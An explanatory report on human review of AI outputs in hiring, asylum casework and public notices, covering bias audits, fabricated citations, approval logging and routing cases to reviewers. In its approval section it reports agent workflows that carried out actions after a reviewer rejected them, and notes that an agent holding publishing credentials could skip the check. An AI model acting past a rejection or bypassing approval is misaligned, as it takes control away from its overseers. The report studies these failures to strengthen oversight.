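# Human review of automated decisions as a safeguard against AI bias and misinformation

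## What human review of automated decisions is meant to do

Many organisations use software to make or recommend decisions about people, or to draft text for the public, and then have a person check the result. Employers do this with job applications, insurers with claims, and public agencies with web pages and policy papers. The person is meant to catch the software's errors before they harm anyone, or at least correct them afterwards. *Human-in-the-loop review* means that a person examines an AI output and can change or stop it, either before it takes effect or on appeal. The *checkpoint* is the stage where this happens, and the *reviewer* is the person who does it, whatever their job title.

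Suppose an employer receives several hundred applications for one job. A language model scores each résumé, and a recruiter reads them from the highest score down until the interview slots are full. Two applicants have the same education and work history, but one has a name that most American readers would take for a Black person's, and the model ranks her a hundred places lower. Her score is a *discriminatory recommendation*, an output that treats people differently by group without a relevant difference between them. The employer relies on the recruiter to notice this and move her up.

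*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models on pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. There were four pairs for each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, and the models answered yes or no to a phone screen for each applicant. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, passed only the White-named applicant in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names, and most passed Black-named applicants more often, by up to 3.01 points.

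Human review also applies when a public agency drafts information with AI and has officials approve it. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). Some of the academic works in its reference list did not exist. The responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft later that month. He said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included "without proper verification", according to Reuters in *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). An invented reference is *misinformation* in the broad sense, which covers false or misleading claims whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In the United States, a federal judge halted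 new health department rules on teen pregnancy grants after finding that they relied on studies that appear not to exist, as Vohnoutka (2026) reports in *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*.

Malatsi concluded that AI use needs "vigilant human oversight", according to allAfrica's *Minister Announces Withdrawal of Draft AI Policy*. But people had already approved the draft twice at the highest level of government, and apparently nobody had looked up the references. Human reviewers can catch errors only if they examine a document rather than just approve it.

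### Approving, monitoring and hearing appeals

The phrase "human oversight" covers several jobs. An approver sees each output and must consent before it goes out, like a recruiter who confirms every rejection or an editor who clears every page. A monitor watches a system that runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong, like a personnel analyst who follows the weekly pass rates or an official who reads a sample of a chatbot's answers. Monitoring counts as human-in-the-loop review only where the monitor can change or stop the outputs they examine. Someone who hears appeals comes in last and sees only the cases in which somebody complained.

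The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, concentrates on people who supervise a system while it operates, because they can still step in before an output takes effect (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). In a later self-assessment list for those institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS also asks for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. This is a much larger power than the right to change one score, and an approver may well not have it.

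People can appeal a decision only if they know there is something to appeal. This works tolerably well for public text, because anyone can read it. Press reports set off the South African department's internal review. In the United States, a National Weather Service office posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on an AI-generated map that showed the nonexistent towns of "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the post came down the day the Washington Post asked about it. A rejected job applicant is in a far worse position, because she gets only a short email, may not know that software scored her, and never meets a similar applicant who got the interview.

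### Random errors, biased patterns and false statements

Whether a reviewer can catch a mistake depends on where the evidence of it is. Suppose the model misreads a date on a résumé and turns six years in a job into six months. This is a random error, so it may affect one applicant but not the next. The evidence is in the applicant's file, and a recruiter who reads the résumé can see that it doesn't match the score.

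One applicant's file shows almost no evidence of systematic bias, so a single rejection cannot prove it. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants in a matched pair the same answer about 94% of the time. When the answers differed, they favored one group about twice as often as the other. By a rough calculation from the reported counts, an investigator would need about 1,000 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Recruiters see real applicants one at a time, without a matched applicant for comparison.

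A rule of thumb does not help much either, because the direction of the bias changes from model to model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit that compared ratings of named résumés with ratings of nameless copies, found similar variation. One model gave higher ratings only to female names on a résumé for a human resources job, and another marked down both men and women on a résumé for a fraud-related job. A recruiter who routinely raised women's scores would add to the bias of some of these models. Paired tests and comparisons of pass rates by group do detect the bias, but they are closer to auditing than to reading résumés.

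The evidence that a statement is false lies outside the text. An invented reference has an author, a title and a year, like a real one, and the sentence that cites it may be grammatical and plausible. One search can show whether a reference exists, but nothing on the page shows which of two hundred references needs that search, so the editor must check them all or guess. Reviewers can miss even visible nonsense. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told the Washington Post that people without training in double-checking place names and logos will not realise they are making a mistake.

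### Counting a reviewer's successes and failures

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence for it warrants. It can lead people to act on a wrong output (a *commission error*) or to miss a problem that the tool didn't flag (an *omission error*). A recruiter makes a commission error when she rejects a qualified applicant because the score is low. An editor makes an omission error when he corrects the three sentences that a checking tool highlighted but misses a fourth false one because the tool didn't highlight it.

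An *override* is a reviewer's decision to change or reject the AI output, rightly or wrongly. The EDPS checklist suggests that organisations track how often reviewers override and how many errors they detect. The first number means little without the second, because a recruiter who changes one score in ten may be correcting the model's mistakes or adding her own. Among the outputs a reviewer sees, the *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the *wrongful override rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. The *residual error* is the share of all final decisions or texts that are wrong.

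If the reviewer sees every output, a share *e* of outputs is wrong, the detection rate is *d* and the wrongful override rate is *w*, then

residual error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 100 of 1,000 scores wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of those errors but wrongly changes 5% of the 900 correct scores, which adds 45 errors. Review therefore reduces the total from 100 to 85. If a better model gets only 40 of 1,000 scores wrong, the same reviewer, still correcting 60% of errors, misses 16 and adds 48. Review then raises the total from 40 to 64, even though she is as accurate as before.

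Calculating a detection rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and in ordinary operation nobody knows this. An organisation can get round the problem by placing *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes, among real cases and checking whether reviewers catch them. The EDPS lists such "anomaly injections" in its checklist, on condition that they do not harm anyone or make the operators perform worse.

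### Three conditions

Human review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer can recognise an error, is willing to act against the system, and has the power to do so.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw on the philosophy of moral responsibility and reach nearly the same list. The reviewer must have "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about the situation, and "causal power", which means being able to make a real difference to it. They split willingness into "fitting intentions", which means wanting to reduce the risk, and enough self-control to stay focused on the task and follow through. A reviewer whose job is so dull that any normal person's attention would drift does not meet the self-control condition, however good their intentions.

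A reviewer can recognize an error without perfect knowledge if she knows enough to see that something is wrong and what would help. The editor with a list of references can learn enough if she has time to look them up. The recruiter with one résumé on the screen mostly cannot recognize a biased pattern, however careful she is, because she has no other cases to compare.

Reviewers who understand a decision may still be unwilling to override it. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare claimants' reported income between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices. According to the EDPS, they understood enough to override the system and in theory had the power to do so, but management rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed the notices without proper review.

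Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the outcome. Poland's employment service is a close example. Its advisors could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. How much power a reviewer needs depends on the setting. For a tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the reviewer can disregard the output and report the problem to the provider.

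A single wrong output has to get past all three conditions to end up corrected, which means that moderate weaknesses multiply. Say a reviewer recognises 70% of the errors, acts on 80% of those, and the organisation lets 90% of those corrections stand. The detection rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%, although no single figure looks alarming. (The name "detection rate" is slightly misleading for this reason: an error that the reviewer spots and leaves in place does not count.)

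Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who has knowledge, power and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. An organisation that keeps a reviewer but withholds the knowledge or the power can still blame the reviewer when things go wrong, while the applicant or the reader gets very little protection. The EDPS also warns that organisations may use reviewers in this way to deflect accountability.

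The assumption may still be true. Sterz and colleagues call the record mixed, citing cases in which operators found a system's errors and others in which people missed wrong outputs or overrode accurate ones. People may also be better than a model at judging unusual cases or considering ethics and social norms, which is a large part of why lawmakers want them involved.

### Cockpits, control rooms and the ironies of automation

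Engineers and psychologists had doubts about this arrangement decades before language models existed. They had seen the problem in aircraft cockpits and industrial plants, where automatic control did the routine work and a human operator stood by for the rest. In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic statement of the problem, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, often the hardest ones, and little support for doing them.

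The operator is also out of practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills and knowledge both fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have become a novice again by the time he has to take over. He takes over when something is wrong and the task calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

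Monitoring the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Mackworth in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem arises if the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than people do. The person monitoring it then has no clear basis for judging which decisions to accept, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

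Not all of this applies to office work. A recruiter does not operate physical equipment and usually has more than a few seconds to act. Hiring is also not the kind of fully specified problem that a computer is bound to solve faster and more exactly, so she may have good reasons to disagree with a score. But skill does seem to fade in office work too. Someone who has read thousands of résumés without scores has a judgement that a new colleague, who has only seen them with scores, may never develop.

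Errors in automated office work are harder to notice than errors in an industrial plant. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and a plant that drifts far enough from normal operation will eventually show it. But nothing alerts a reviewer when software ranks a qualified applicant 300th or produces a correctly formatted citation to an article that doesn't exist.

The EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent human correction should not be in production. But reviewers of a system that seldom needs correction get the least practice and have the most reason to stop checking. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training its human operators.

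## Where review is placed in a decision or publishing process

An organisation can place human review at five points. The reviewer can judge a case before seeing the AI output, decide with the output in view, approve the system's decision before it goes out, audit a sample of decisions that have already taken effect, or hear an appeal. Each position gives the reviewer different information and a different delay and workload. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about people who oversee AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The same reviewer will therefore catch different errors in different positions.

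### The person judges first

A recruiter can read a résumé and record her own verdict before seeing the AI system's score, then keep the verdict or change it. The order matters because people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this anchoring effect among the biases that weaken oversight.

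A Dutch platform for academic jobs uses software that sorts CVs for a hiring committee and learns from the committee's labels. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) built and then audited it, as they describe in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*. When a committee member labels a CV irrelevant but the software has scored it highly, or the reverse, the software flags the conflict and prompts the member to look again. The member can keep the label, but because the CVs are already sorted and scored, the member's first judgement isn't fully independent.

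Having the recruiter judge each résumé before seeing the model's verdict saves the employer no reading time. At three minutes a résumé, 400 résumés take 20 hours, and every disagreement adds a little more. Comparing the verdicts also misses mistakes that the recruiter and the model share. If both mark down a candidate for a two-year career break that has no bearing on the job, their verdicts match and nobody checks the résumé again.

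### The AI advises and the person decides

The UK Home Office works this way on asylum claims. One tool summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, and another finds and summarises policy information about countries of origin. Both generate text with the language model GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026). The Home Office fully rolled out the policy tool in July 2025 and the interview tool in April 2026. The caseworker receives the interview summary, still has the transcript, and makes the decision.

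The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in which caseworkers with AI summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. The policy tool saved 37 minutes a case. The 23 minutes came out of the time spent on the transcript, which is where a caseworker would find anything the summary left out. If an applicant mentions on page 38 that the police came to her brother's house and the summary omits it, the caseworker may not notice, because the summary reads just as smoothly without it. The pilot summaries also had no references to the transcript, so even a suspicious caseworker had no quick way to check them.

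The Home Office had assessors examine a sample of the decisions and found no effect on quality. That result applies only to screened summaries, because technical specialists had read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. At that rate, about one in eleven summaries sent to caseworkers would be faulty without the screening. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, but they would be unlikely to notice the effect of a missing fact if they had never seen it.

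Asked in a parliamentary question in April 2026 how the department keeps inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers, the minister replied in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) that the tool is an aid and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. This is true of the formal decision, but according to a legal opinion covered by EIN, a UK immigration-law information service, both tools create new text for caseworkers to consider and so filter the evidence before they weigh it.

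### The person approves before release

In the third arrangement, the system produces a finished result, and a person must approve, edit or reject each one before it takes effect or is published. The BBC chose this for a trial of AI-written bullet-point summaries, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). Journalists generate the summaries with a single approved prompt, then review and edit every one before publication. These conditions are close to ideal for review because the text is short and the journalist can compare it with the full article.

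A recruiter who must approve 340 rejections, at 30 seconds each, needs nearly three hours and may well start approving them in batches. Mitchell and colleagues describe this "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents. Changing how much each approval covers doesn't solve the problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves only a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. A reviewer who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

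The reviewer's decision also has to control what the software does next. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents act when a person approves and stop when a person rejects. In paired tests, seven of 300 approved tasks remained unfinished. More seriously, four publicly available workflows for n8n, an automation platform, carried out the protected action after the reviewer rejected it. In hiring, the same failure would send applicants a batch of rejection emails that the recruiter had refused to approve.

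### The output takes effect and someone audits a sample

An audit doesn't delay decisions, because the reviewer examines a sample of them after they have taken effect. She can spend as long as she needs on each one. She may be able to reverse individual decisions, and if the sample shows problems, she can ask for changes to the system or have it switched off.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) uses audits to determine which payments software may handle by itself. In one example, auditors checked 6,643 past decisions, on average about 15 days old, and found 85 errors, or 1.3%. A cautious estimate that allows for chance put the error rate at 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the software could approve the lowest-risk payments automatically. It could not block any payment automatically, and people reviewed the rest. These reviews and the continuing audits totaled 798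 for 3,267 payments, or about one for every four payments.

A random 10% audit misses nine in ten individual errors. If a software fault harms five applicants, the sample has only a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and by then the employer may have filled the job. Audits are much better at finding biased patterns, provided the sample includes rejected applicants. The auditor may also need information that the scoring tool lacks. Mohammadi and colleagues' software removes names and works without applicants' identities, so they want the committee to compare outcomes by group outside the tool. The sample also needs to be large enough. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but its pilots were too small to test every characteristic.

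### The affected person appeals

An appeal reviewer receives one case, along with the complaint and perhaps new evidence, and can usually reverse the decision. The affected person has to wait for the outcome. UK asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to EIN.

One advantage of appeals over the other placements is that the person who complains often knows what the system missed. The asylum applicant remembers telling the interviewer about the police at her brother's house. If the refusal letter omits this, she can point to page 38, even if she doesn't know that software summarised her interview. But the letter must give enough reasons for her to notice the omission.

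A job applicant rejected in a short email seldom has enough information to appeal. Appeals also miss nearly all errors that favour the person being assessed. An unqualified applicant who gets an interview because the model misread a date has no reason to appeal.

### How a ranking hides applicants from the recruiter

Oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) observes about AI in public services. In hiring, most outputs may never reach a reviewer.

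In a hiring process with 500 applicants, a filter might first remove 100 for lacking a certificate or living too far away. The model then ranks the other 400, and the recruiter reads the top 60, which gives her enough people to interview. If an applicant who belongs in 40th place is ranked 140th, the recruiter never opens that applicant's file, so her skill as a reader and her freedom to change scores can't correct the error.

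Suppose the filter and the model together underrate 40 qualified applicants, four of whom still reach the top 60 that the recruiter reviews. If she catches three of those four, her detection rate is 75%, because it counts only the errors in that group, but the process has corrected only three of the 40 errors.

The filter can do more harm than the ranking because it can remove qualified candidates before a person sees them. In a simulation with 1,000 pairs of résumés and jobs, *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) found that a keyword filter let through only 45% of the qualified candidates, compared with 92% for software that matches on meaning. Some filters are legitimate, such as a check for a work permit. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends keeping these out of the overall score and showing separately what each one did,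 where the rule came from and when someone may override it.

The way an employer runs the model also changes the shortlist a recruiter reviews. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, screened 600 constructed résumé-job pairs in two ways. In one, the model judged each pair in a single step. In the other, an AI agent for the employer and another for the candidate exchanged evidence before deciding. With GPT-5.5, the single step advanced 33.3% of applications and the two agents advanced 39.3%. The two agents also rejected some applications that the single step had advanced, so they were not simply more lenient. A recruiter who sees only one shortlist cannot tell which applicants the other procedure would have advanced.

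An employer can avoid some of this by using the software only to set the reading order. Mohammadi and colleagues tested their tool on 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant to the job. A committee that followed the tool's order would reach 95% of the relevant CVs after reading 49% of the pile. In an arbitrary order, it would have to read 95% of the pile. The researchers later found that the better CVs in this set were also longer, but a trained model did about as well on a new set with more even lengths. As long as the committee reads everything, a bad ranking only delays a good candidate. If the committee gets tired and stops halfway, the ranking acts as a filter, and about seven of the 150 relevant candidates are never considered.

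The recruiter with 500 applications cannot read them all, but in about an hour she could read 20 résumés drawn at random from the 440 she would otherwise never open. If 36 of those 440 people were wrongly excluded, the chance that her sample includes at least one of them is over 80%. She would still miss most of the 36, but she could learn that qualified people are falling below the cutoff.

### An AI-drafted notice, from sources to publication

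Public text goes through more steps, and information can be lost at each one. Suppose a city housing department wants to announce a heating grant governed by three documents: the grant rules, an eligibility guide, and a recent amendment that exempts pensioners from the income test. The drafting software retrieves the rules and the guide but misses the amendment.

An official checks the draft's twelve factual statements against the documents that the software cited, and all twelve match. But the draft omits the exemption, so the official has no statement about it to check, and pensioners who read the notice will conclude that they earn too much to apply. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness, based on interviews with 16 media professionals. AI research tools affect which sources a journalist sees,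 and nothing in the finished story shows what is missing. The interviewees mostly regarded this as an accuracy problem that better prompts or models would fix. As a simple precaution, the housing department could ask someone who knows the grant to list the governing documents before the software drafts anything. The official would then check the draft against that list as well as the software's citations.

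The head of department signs off version 4 of the English text. The department then has software translate it into Polish, and "up to €500" becomes "€500". Meanwhile, a web editor runs the English text through a plain-language tool, which changes "you may qualify" to "you qualify". The head approved neither change, but the department publishes both texts under her name. Yu and colleagues warn that when AI rewrites news stories for different audiences, the versions keep the same subject but can differ in essential claims and qualifications. Each version therefore needs its own check, and the Polish one needs a reviewer who reads both languages.

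### Why the approved version must be the published version

An organisation can publish a false statement because the reviewer wrongly approved it, or because it used her approval to publish a different text. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, separate these two failures because they need different remedies. Better checking helps with the first. For the second, the organisation must ensure that an approval covers one exact text and lapses when anyone changes it.

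Alpay and Alpay's results cast doubt on letting software recheck small changes. They gave the checker from a working publication system 900 AI-written answers that people had already compared with the sources. The largest version of the checker approved 291 of the 302 answers with unsupported statements. With a simpler prompt, the same model approved only 41 of them, but it also held back a third of the sound answers. In another test, models revised answers that the checker had approved, and the system published the final revision if it passed a recheck and otherwise restored an approved version. The published answers had an error rate 9 percentage points higher than the originals, although with only 65 answers this could be chance.

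The usual technical solution is a *content hash*, a short code that software calculates from the exact characters of a text. If someone changes a single comma, the code changes. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose storing the hash with the approval and giving the publishing credentials only to a component that checks the text against that hash. If the web editor's text doesn't match version 4, the component doesn't publish it and sends it back to a reviewer. The credentials are restricted because an AI agent that can log in to the website itself can skip the check.

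Updates also need care. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which deals with AI-drafted rules for sharing data, reviewers read each draft as a set of changes to the published version. A change whose effect is unclear from the comparison goes to two approvers. Each approval works only once and expires quickly. These limits suit the heating grant because the facts behind a notice can change while the text stays the same. If the city adopts the pensioner exemption the day after sign-off, version 4 will still match its hash but will be wrong, so the approval has to cover the version of the sources too.

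### What the log must record

The log entry "Approved by the head of department, 4 March" is not enough, because it doesn't identify the text she approved or what she had in front of her. A useful log for the heating-grant notice would contain at least the following.

| Step | What to record | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Each document and its version, and any known gaps | Whether the amendment was missing from the start |
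| Draft | The model, the prompt and the full text | Which statements the software wrote |
| Claim check | Each statement, the passage that supports it, and the checker's name | Whether anyone checked the €500 limit, and against what |
| Edits | Every change, with its author and time | Who changed "may qualify" |
| Sign-off | The approver's name and role, the time, the hash of the text, the evidence she saw, and the approval rules then in force | Exactly what the head approved |
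| Translation | The hashes of the English and Polish texts, and the reviewer's name | Whether the translator worked from version 4 |
| Publication | The time and the hash of each text on the website | Whether readers got the approved text |

Most of the sign-off entries come from Bindschaedler and colleagues. The entry for known gaps follows *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting scientific papers that logs missing information and unresolved risks for each section. This entry is the only one in the table that might have revealed the pensioner exemption before publication. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) would add the total effort, including the time people spend on checking and repairs, to show whether the AI draft saved any work.

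Such records can settle disputes quickly. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of an advertising agency whose client denies approving a tagline. The agency has an email that reads "looks great let's go", but the sender has left the client's company and nobody is sure which version the email referred to. If the agency had a signed approval containing the hash of the approved version, it could check the published advertisement against that hash.

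Publishers in the EU now have a further reason to keep these records. Under an EU rule that took effect on 2 August 2026, whether a publisher must disclose AI-generated text on public matters depends on how it organises editorial oversight and responsibility, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026). Yu and colleagues explain that text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that relies on this exemption will want to show that the review covered the published version.

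Logs can also be used to identify which shortcuts cause trouble. Bindschaedler and colleagues rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. In the translation cases, they traced extra disagreement with the human decisions to a single rule that let some texts skip review. They have not tried the design in a live approval process. The design cannot reconstruct anything the reviewer saw outside the system, and a head of department could sign without reading and still leave a complete record with matching hashes.

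## Which cases go to a person, and what review can add

An organisation that handles 10,000 cases a year could have a reviewer check all of the AI's outputs, some of them or none. Checking everything can add more errors than it removes, as in the earlier example with 1,000 scores.

To compare the options, the residual-error formula has to allow for outputs that nobody reviews. As before, *e* is the AI's error rate and *d* is the detection rate. Let *f* be the wrongful override rate, and let *w* and *r* be the shares of wrong and right outputs that reach the reviewer. (In the simpler formula for full review, *w* stood for the wrongful override rate.) Then

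residual error = *e*(1 − *wd*) + (1 − *e*)*rf*

The term *e*(1 − *wd*) covers wrong outputs that stay wrong because the reviewer never saw them or didn't correct them. The term (1 − *e*)*rf* covers correct outputs that the reviewer made wrong.

Suppose the reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong outputs she sees and makes 2% of the right ones wrong. The table applies the formula to 10,000 cases. The inputs are illustrative, and an organisation would have to measure its own, for instance by planting known errors among the cases under review.

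| AI error rate | What the reviewer sees | Errors that remain | Errors she adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 5% | Everything | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 5% | A random 20% | 440 | 38 | 478 |
| 5% | The least confident 20%, holding 60% of the errors | 320 | 34 | 354 |
| 2% | Nothing | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 2% | Everything | 80 | 196 | 276 |
| 2% | The least confident 20%, holding 60% of the errors | 128 | 38 | 166 |

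Review reduces the total when it corrects more outputs than it spoils, which means when *ewd* > (1 − *e*)*rf*. With full review, *w* and *r* are both 1, and the condition becomes

*e* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

This reviewer's break-even error rate is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%, so full review helps at an error rate of 5% and does harm at 2%.

The same test works for any batch of cases and shows why partial review leaves fewer errors than full review in the table. At the 5% error rate, the least confident 2,000 cases contain 300 errors, or 15%, far above the break-even point. The other 8,000 contain 200 errors, or 2.5%, which is below it. If the reviewer also checks those 8,000, she corrects 120 errors but adds 156, so the total rises from 354 to 390.

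The calculation assumes that she is equally good at every case, but cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. If she corrected only 40% of the errors in the least confident batch, 414 errors would remain instead of 354. The calculation also gives every error equal weight, although a wrongly refused benefit may matter far more than a misspelt street name.

### Routing by confidence, by stakes or at random

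The simplest way to select cases for review is to set a confidence threshold. The system gives each output a confidence score, releases those above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. A model that sorts cases into categories usually produces a probability for each category, which can serve as the score. For a model that writes text, one method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree.

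In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used this method at Google DeepMind. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and had it check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. A confidence threshold of 0.62 sent 280 sentences, or 15%, to people. The reported accuracies imply that these sentences contained nearly half of the fact-checker's errors.

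Sending a system's least confident outputs to a reviewer puts far more errors in front of a person than picking outputs at random, but it still leaves many unchecked. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how reliable a language model's answers are, reports a test in which the least confident half of the outputs contained 83% of the errors. Of the 571 outputs that the system labelled reliable, 27 (4.7%) were wrong. An organisation has to decide whether it can accept that error rate before it stops checking those outputs. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes using expert evaluations to decide which answers to release without review. Experts grade AI answers by the standards they apply to their own work, and the organisation then automates as much as it can while controlling the error rate among the released answers.

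Confidence says nothing about what an error would cost or whether a reviewer could fix it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers for review by a score that includes both:

review value = (risk of error × ease of repair × impact) / cost of review

The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Ranking by risk alone or by review value filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But the available evidence could fix about 102 of the errors in the queue ranked by review value, compared with about 43 in the one ranked by risk.

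Despite the gain, the errors left unreviewed were more severe on balance than under the risk ranking. Nearly all the wrong figures reached the queue because they are easy to repair, but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim did. Park and colleagues simulated the repairs with fixed rules and gave no credit for blocking an answer. That matters for a public agency, because an editor who can't work out the correct wording of a notice can still stop it from going out.

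Like an audit, selecting cases for review at random finds few individual errors. But it includes outputs the model scores as high-confidence, which a confidence threshold would never send to a reviewer.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold selects cases for human review based only on how likely the model is to be right. Suppose a model's confidence is 70% on each of two résumés. One lists a foreign degree that the recruiter knows well, and she would judge that résumé correctly 90% of the time. The other describes technical work she doesn't understand, and she would be right 60% of the time. A threshold would send her both résumés or neither, but she should review only the first.

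*Learning to defer* means training a system to make this comparison. The idea goes back to work by Chow in 1957 on classifiers that can decline to answer. Madras and colleagues extended it in 2018 to take account of the person who receives the declined cases, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, recount. For a case *x*, let *y* be the correct answer, *a*(*x*) the AI's answer and *m* the person's answer. Let *s*(*x*) be 1 if the system sends the case to the person and 0 if it keeps it. Training tries to minimise

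E[(1 − *s*(*x*)) · 1{*a*(*x*) ≠ *y*} + *s*(*x*) · 1{*m* ≠ *y*}]

Here E means the average over cases, and 1{...} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In words, the system counts the AI's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the person's mistakes on the cases it hands over, and tries to make the total as small as possible. The best possible rule is to hand over a case when

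P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*)

A case should go to a person when her chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the most likely answer given the information available to the model. Her chance can be higher because she may have information the model lacks.

A computer can't easily minimise a count of mistakes directly, because small changes to the model usually leave the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag found a workable substitute in 2020. They gave the model an extra possible answer, "ask the person". For each example, training raises the score of the correct answer, and also raises the score of "ask the person" if the person got it right. In use, the system hands over the case if "ask the person" scores highest.

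Training a system this way requires past cases with both the person's answer and the correct one. A fact-checking organisation may have them, but an employer mostly doesn't, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. If the employer uses its recruiters' past decisions as the correct answers, the recruiters will appear to make no mistakes, and the system will learn their biases as well. The training objective doesn't account for the reviewer's time, so the system may send her more cases than she can read.

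Another difficulty is that a reviewer's accuracy can change, even within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether a reviewer's recent answers were right and adjusts how many cases it sends her. It outperformed standard learning to defer on three tasks, but the reviewers were simulated. The system also needs feedback on whether her answers were right, and in practice that feedback may arrive late or not at all.

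Handing a case to a person can itself change how that person decides. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. On the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians without AI chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% when clinicians saw the AI's mostly wrong predictions. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of those predictions. Their accuracy was between the two, but they missed needed treatments more often than clinicians without AI did.

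The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the routing was far better than a real system could manage. Perhaps some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Whatever the reason, an organisation can't assume that reviewers will be as accurate on cases they're told the AI has declined as they are on ordinary cases.

### Confident errors and changed conditions

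Sending low-confidence outputs to a person works only if wrong outputs tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones. The scores don't have to be accurate as probabilities. If a model gives 95% confidence to outputs that are right 80% of the time, and 85% to outputs that are right 60% of the time, a threshold of 90% still separates the safer outputs from the riskier ones.

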